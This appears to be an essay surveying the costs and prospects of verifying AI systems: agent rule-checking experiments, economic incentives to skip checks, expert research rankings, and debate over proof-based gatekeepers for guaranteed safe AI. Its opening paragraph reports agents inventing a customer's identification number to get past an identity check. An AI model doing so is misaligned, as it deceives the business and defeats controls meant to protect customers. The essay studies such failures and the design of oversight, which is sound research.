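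The protected design used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. It blocked at least one action in up to 94% of tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none in the more complex retail tests. A common violation was inventing a customer's identification number to get past a required identity check.

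These figures don't isolate the cost of the check, because the protected design also added a planning step. A strict check may also prevent more than the experiment showed, since the software let an action through after three failed attempts so that the task could continue. Better models would probably recover from blocks more often, but a company that pays only for detecting violations can still end up with an agent that is expensive to run and rarely finishes its work. The budget also has to cover a safe way to continue, such as handing the customer to a human.

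### Why companies may deploy unverified work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that competition will push companies to skip verification. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience.

| | People can afford to verify the result | People cannot afford to verify it |
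|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone grows as agents take on longer tasks. The first popular AI products were mostly in the safe zone, because a person can judge a chat reply, a picture or a short piece of code in seconds.

Companies have a reason to enter the risk zone because other people bear part of the loss. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of jobs, and each mistake causes damage of 10,000, of which the company pays 1,000. A check that catches every mistake costs 60 per job and prevents an average loss of 100, so it is worth doing for society as a whole. But it saves the company only 10 per job, so the company does better by skipping it, and a competitor that pays for the check has higher costs. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would save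 money by checking. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make companies bear these losses.

They also expect skilled checkers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by first doing simpler versions of it, and companies are automating the entry-level jobs where they would do this. Using AI to check AI may not make up for the shortage if both systems make the same mistakes, as separately written versions of a program tend to do.

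The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that verification will remain dependent on human time. For programs with a formal specification, AI agents now write proofs and a computer checks them. People still have to write and review the specification, which took about 40 minutes per problem for the CLEVER benchmark, but one specification covers every input and can remain valid through many changes to the code. The economic model is a better fit for work that nobody can formally specify, such as legal advice or a research strategy.

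Scientific publishing may already show the effect. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a paper used to discourage many unreliable ones. AI has reduced that effort without making papers much easier to check. Ma thinks better AI would not be enough to solve this, because people who benefit from publishing unreliable work could keep using cheap generators.

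Ma proposes that authors publish a structured map of each paper's claims, evidence and assumptions, which moves work from the readers to the author. If writing a paper takes 1 unit of work and each of ten readers needs 9 units to check it, the total is 91. If making a map takes the author another 5 units but reduces each reader's work to 6, the total falls to 66. Ma has built a prototype, but the reduction in this example is hypothetical, and a careless author could generate a plausible map.

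### What AI developers have set aside

AI companies rarely say how much of their safety effort goes to verification. One recent safety commitment was measured in time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

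Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. If the delay makes AI much safer, it will more likely be because of the work Anthropic does in those six weeks than because dangerous capabilities arrive a few days later.

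Some kinds of verification can be done in six weeks, such as the no-crash proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries. But nobody can currently prove that a frontier model behaves safely, even with unlimited time, because there is no specification or method that works at that scale.

The 14-day wait leaves time for testing. If testers ran 10,000 independent trials a day and saw no failures, they could be 95% confident that the model fails less than about once in 47,000 trials. At that rate, a model that took 10 million actions during research could fail more than 200 times. The bound holds only if the tests resemble the research and the model behaves the same way in both.

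There is little evidence that developers can stretch their budgets by letting AI models choose which safety research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of research proposals. The best model agreed with experts about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by five percentage points, so 60% is weak evidence of any skill. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower.

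The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the chosen research later succeeded. If the experts share a mistaken preference, a model that disagrees with them could be right. But nobody has shown that current models can judge safety proposals well, so this part of the budget still has to go to experts' time.

### What experts would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research on importance and tractability. Importance meant how much success in an area would reduce the risk of harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. Tractability meant how much progress an extra $10 million could bring within two years. Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings, each out of 5.

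Six of the ten highest-scoring areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents came fourth, with 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, which multiply to 19.7 out of a possible 25. O'Brien and colleagues summarise the results as favouring practical evaluation and monitoring over theory.

The ranking is a rough guide at best. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers took part, and they mostly rated areas they worked in, which they may value more highly than outsiders would. Nine people rated the importance of monitoring agents, but only three or four did so for each of the other top five areas. The two-year limit also puts long projects at a disadvantage. Eight areas were rated high for importance but not for tractability at that scale, including some on how models work internally and how to secure the computers they run on. The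 survey closed in March 2025, before the recent fall in the cost of proofs, so opinions about verification may have changed.

A more recent agenda for the security field, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that proofs can remove whole classes of weaknesses instead of fixing them one at a time, and that AI coding agents may make such proofs affordable for much more software. Neither ranking includes a recommended budget share for any area.

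### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want verification to be the foundation of AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design with three parts: a mathematical model of the part of the world that an AI system can affect, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The AI system has to supply a proof with every plan, and a simple gatekeeper carries out the plan only if the proof is valid, so nobody has to verify the AI system itself.

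Suppose an AI system proposes a controller for a power grid, where the frequency must stay within 0.5 hertz of its target. Every second, the controller reduces any deviation to 80% of its size, and changes in demand add at most 0.1 hertz. If the deviation is at most 0.5 hertz now, then a second later it is at most

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5

The range from −0.5 to 0.5 is therefore a certificate that the frequency will stay within the limit. In a real grid with thousands of interacting parts, an AI system might have to search for a long time to find such a certificate, but the gatekeeper could still check it much more easily.

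The MIT physicist Max Tegmark wants governments to require guarantees of this general kind. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argues that it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative bounds on its safety, just as companies may not sell a drug without them. To show that proofs about learned behaviour are possible, he describes software that takes a small network trained to add numbers, extracts the method it learned as a Python program, and proves that program correct in Dafny. He calls this a toy example, and frontier models are many orders of magnitude larger.

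ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has run a programme on this approach since 2024. In November 2025 Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained a major change of plan in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. The agency had opened a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed, because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably learn to do most of this anyway.

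In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that ARIA moved the £18 million for specialised AI into verification tools. The budget formula supports this choice. If AI companies are already making proofs cheaper to generate, public money may achieve more by reducing other costs, such as writing specifications and checking that they express what people want. Ammann expects these two steps to become the main things people have to trust as agents take over the proofs.

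The programme has also become less ambitious about governing AI. It originally sought agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. ARIA now considers timely international agreement less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. One proposed demonstration is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

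### Objections about the physical world

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such guarantees will not cover the AI threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so someone also has to show that the symbols describe the world correctly. If changes in demand can add 0.15 hertz to the grid's deviation instead of the 0.1 assumed in the proof, the frequency can leave the safe range within five seconds, even though the proof contains no mistake.

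Dickson's main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification on its software but not on the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Applied to budgets, this means a proof can prevent only the losses that come from what it covers.

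Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. To prove that a new virus is harmless, Dickson argues, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions would also be hard. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same detail would need about a million times as much storage.

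Dickson also doubts that advanced AI will remove these obstacles in time. AI may help people write proofs, but scientists have spent millions of hours on physical and biological models without coming close to what the guarantees would need. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to inspect a machine's hardware and software continuously to confirm that it matches the one in the proof.

Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that approaches based on specifying correct behaviour have limits in principle, partly because some simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. As with neural networks, NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, so developers may still be able to verify a system they have designed to be easy to verify.

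### Replies

Supporters answer that they never proposed to predict everything a virus might do. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that one of the original proposals was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could accept only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved. The proof would then concern the machine's access controls and would not require simulating a human body. The list would still depend on the board's judgement, and the machine would need protection against tampering.

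They also compare the approach to building bridges. Instead of simulating every atom in a bridge, engineers use design rules that experience has shown to be safe under known conditions, and a computer could prove that a new design follows those rules. This reply works best in fields with long experience, but engineers have no comparable record for the effects of a highly capable AI system on people and institutions.

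A harder objection concerns harm outside the system. An agent could send a series of ordinary requests to a company's database and trigger an unknown fault. To rule this out, a specification would need to describe every system the agent might affect and all of its faults, even those its owners have not discovered. A gatekeeper can block the agent from contacting unapproved systems, but that also prevents some useful work.

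Events since 2024 have weakened some of Dickson's points. He thought major AI support for proofs might require superintelligence, but AI agents have made proofs about software far cheaper without it. Still, he had expected AI to help with proofs, and his main concern was modelling the world, where progress has been less clear. Cryptographic proofs can now show that a provider ran a particular model, which partly answers the worry about chatbots on distant computers, but they do not show that a physical machine matches its design.

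*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the limits of a proof are not a weakness as long as people can inspect them, because every proof depends on a stated property, a model and assumptions. For a budget, this means paying for tests of the assumptions as well as the proof. In the grid example, the operator would need to measure how quickly demand really changes and have a runtime monitor raise an alarm if demand changes faster than 0.1 hertz.

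Competition may limit spending on guarantees even where they are possible. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but objects to treating it as a substitute for other safety work. Developers who restricted themselves to provable tools would fall behind those who built general AI systems. ARIA's lower expectations of an international agreement suggest this problem is serious, since a gatekeeper cannot protect people from AI systems that run without one.

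The two sides disagree much less about ordinary software. Dickson wants developers to keep verifying the code behind AI systems, especially if those systems come to run power plants and water treatment works. ARIA's plan starts with similar infrastructure and cites a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems. According to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, several philanthropic organisations have also asked how to pay for such work before AI-driven attacks overwhelm systems that their owners are slow to repair.

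Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, funded by a RAND research centre, to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up encrypted connections with the WireGuard protocol. The team aims to prove that the code follows the protocol's specification and has no memory errors, on a schedule too short for traditional methods. If the attempt fails, a full account of the work would still help funders, who rarely see what unfinished proofs cost.
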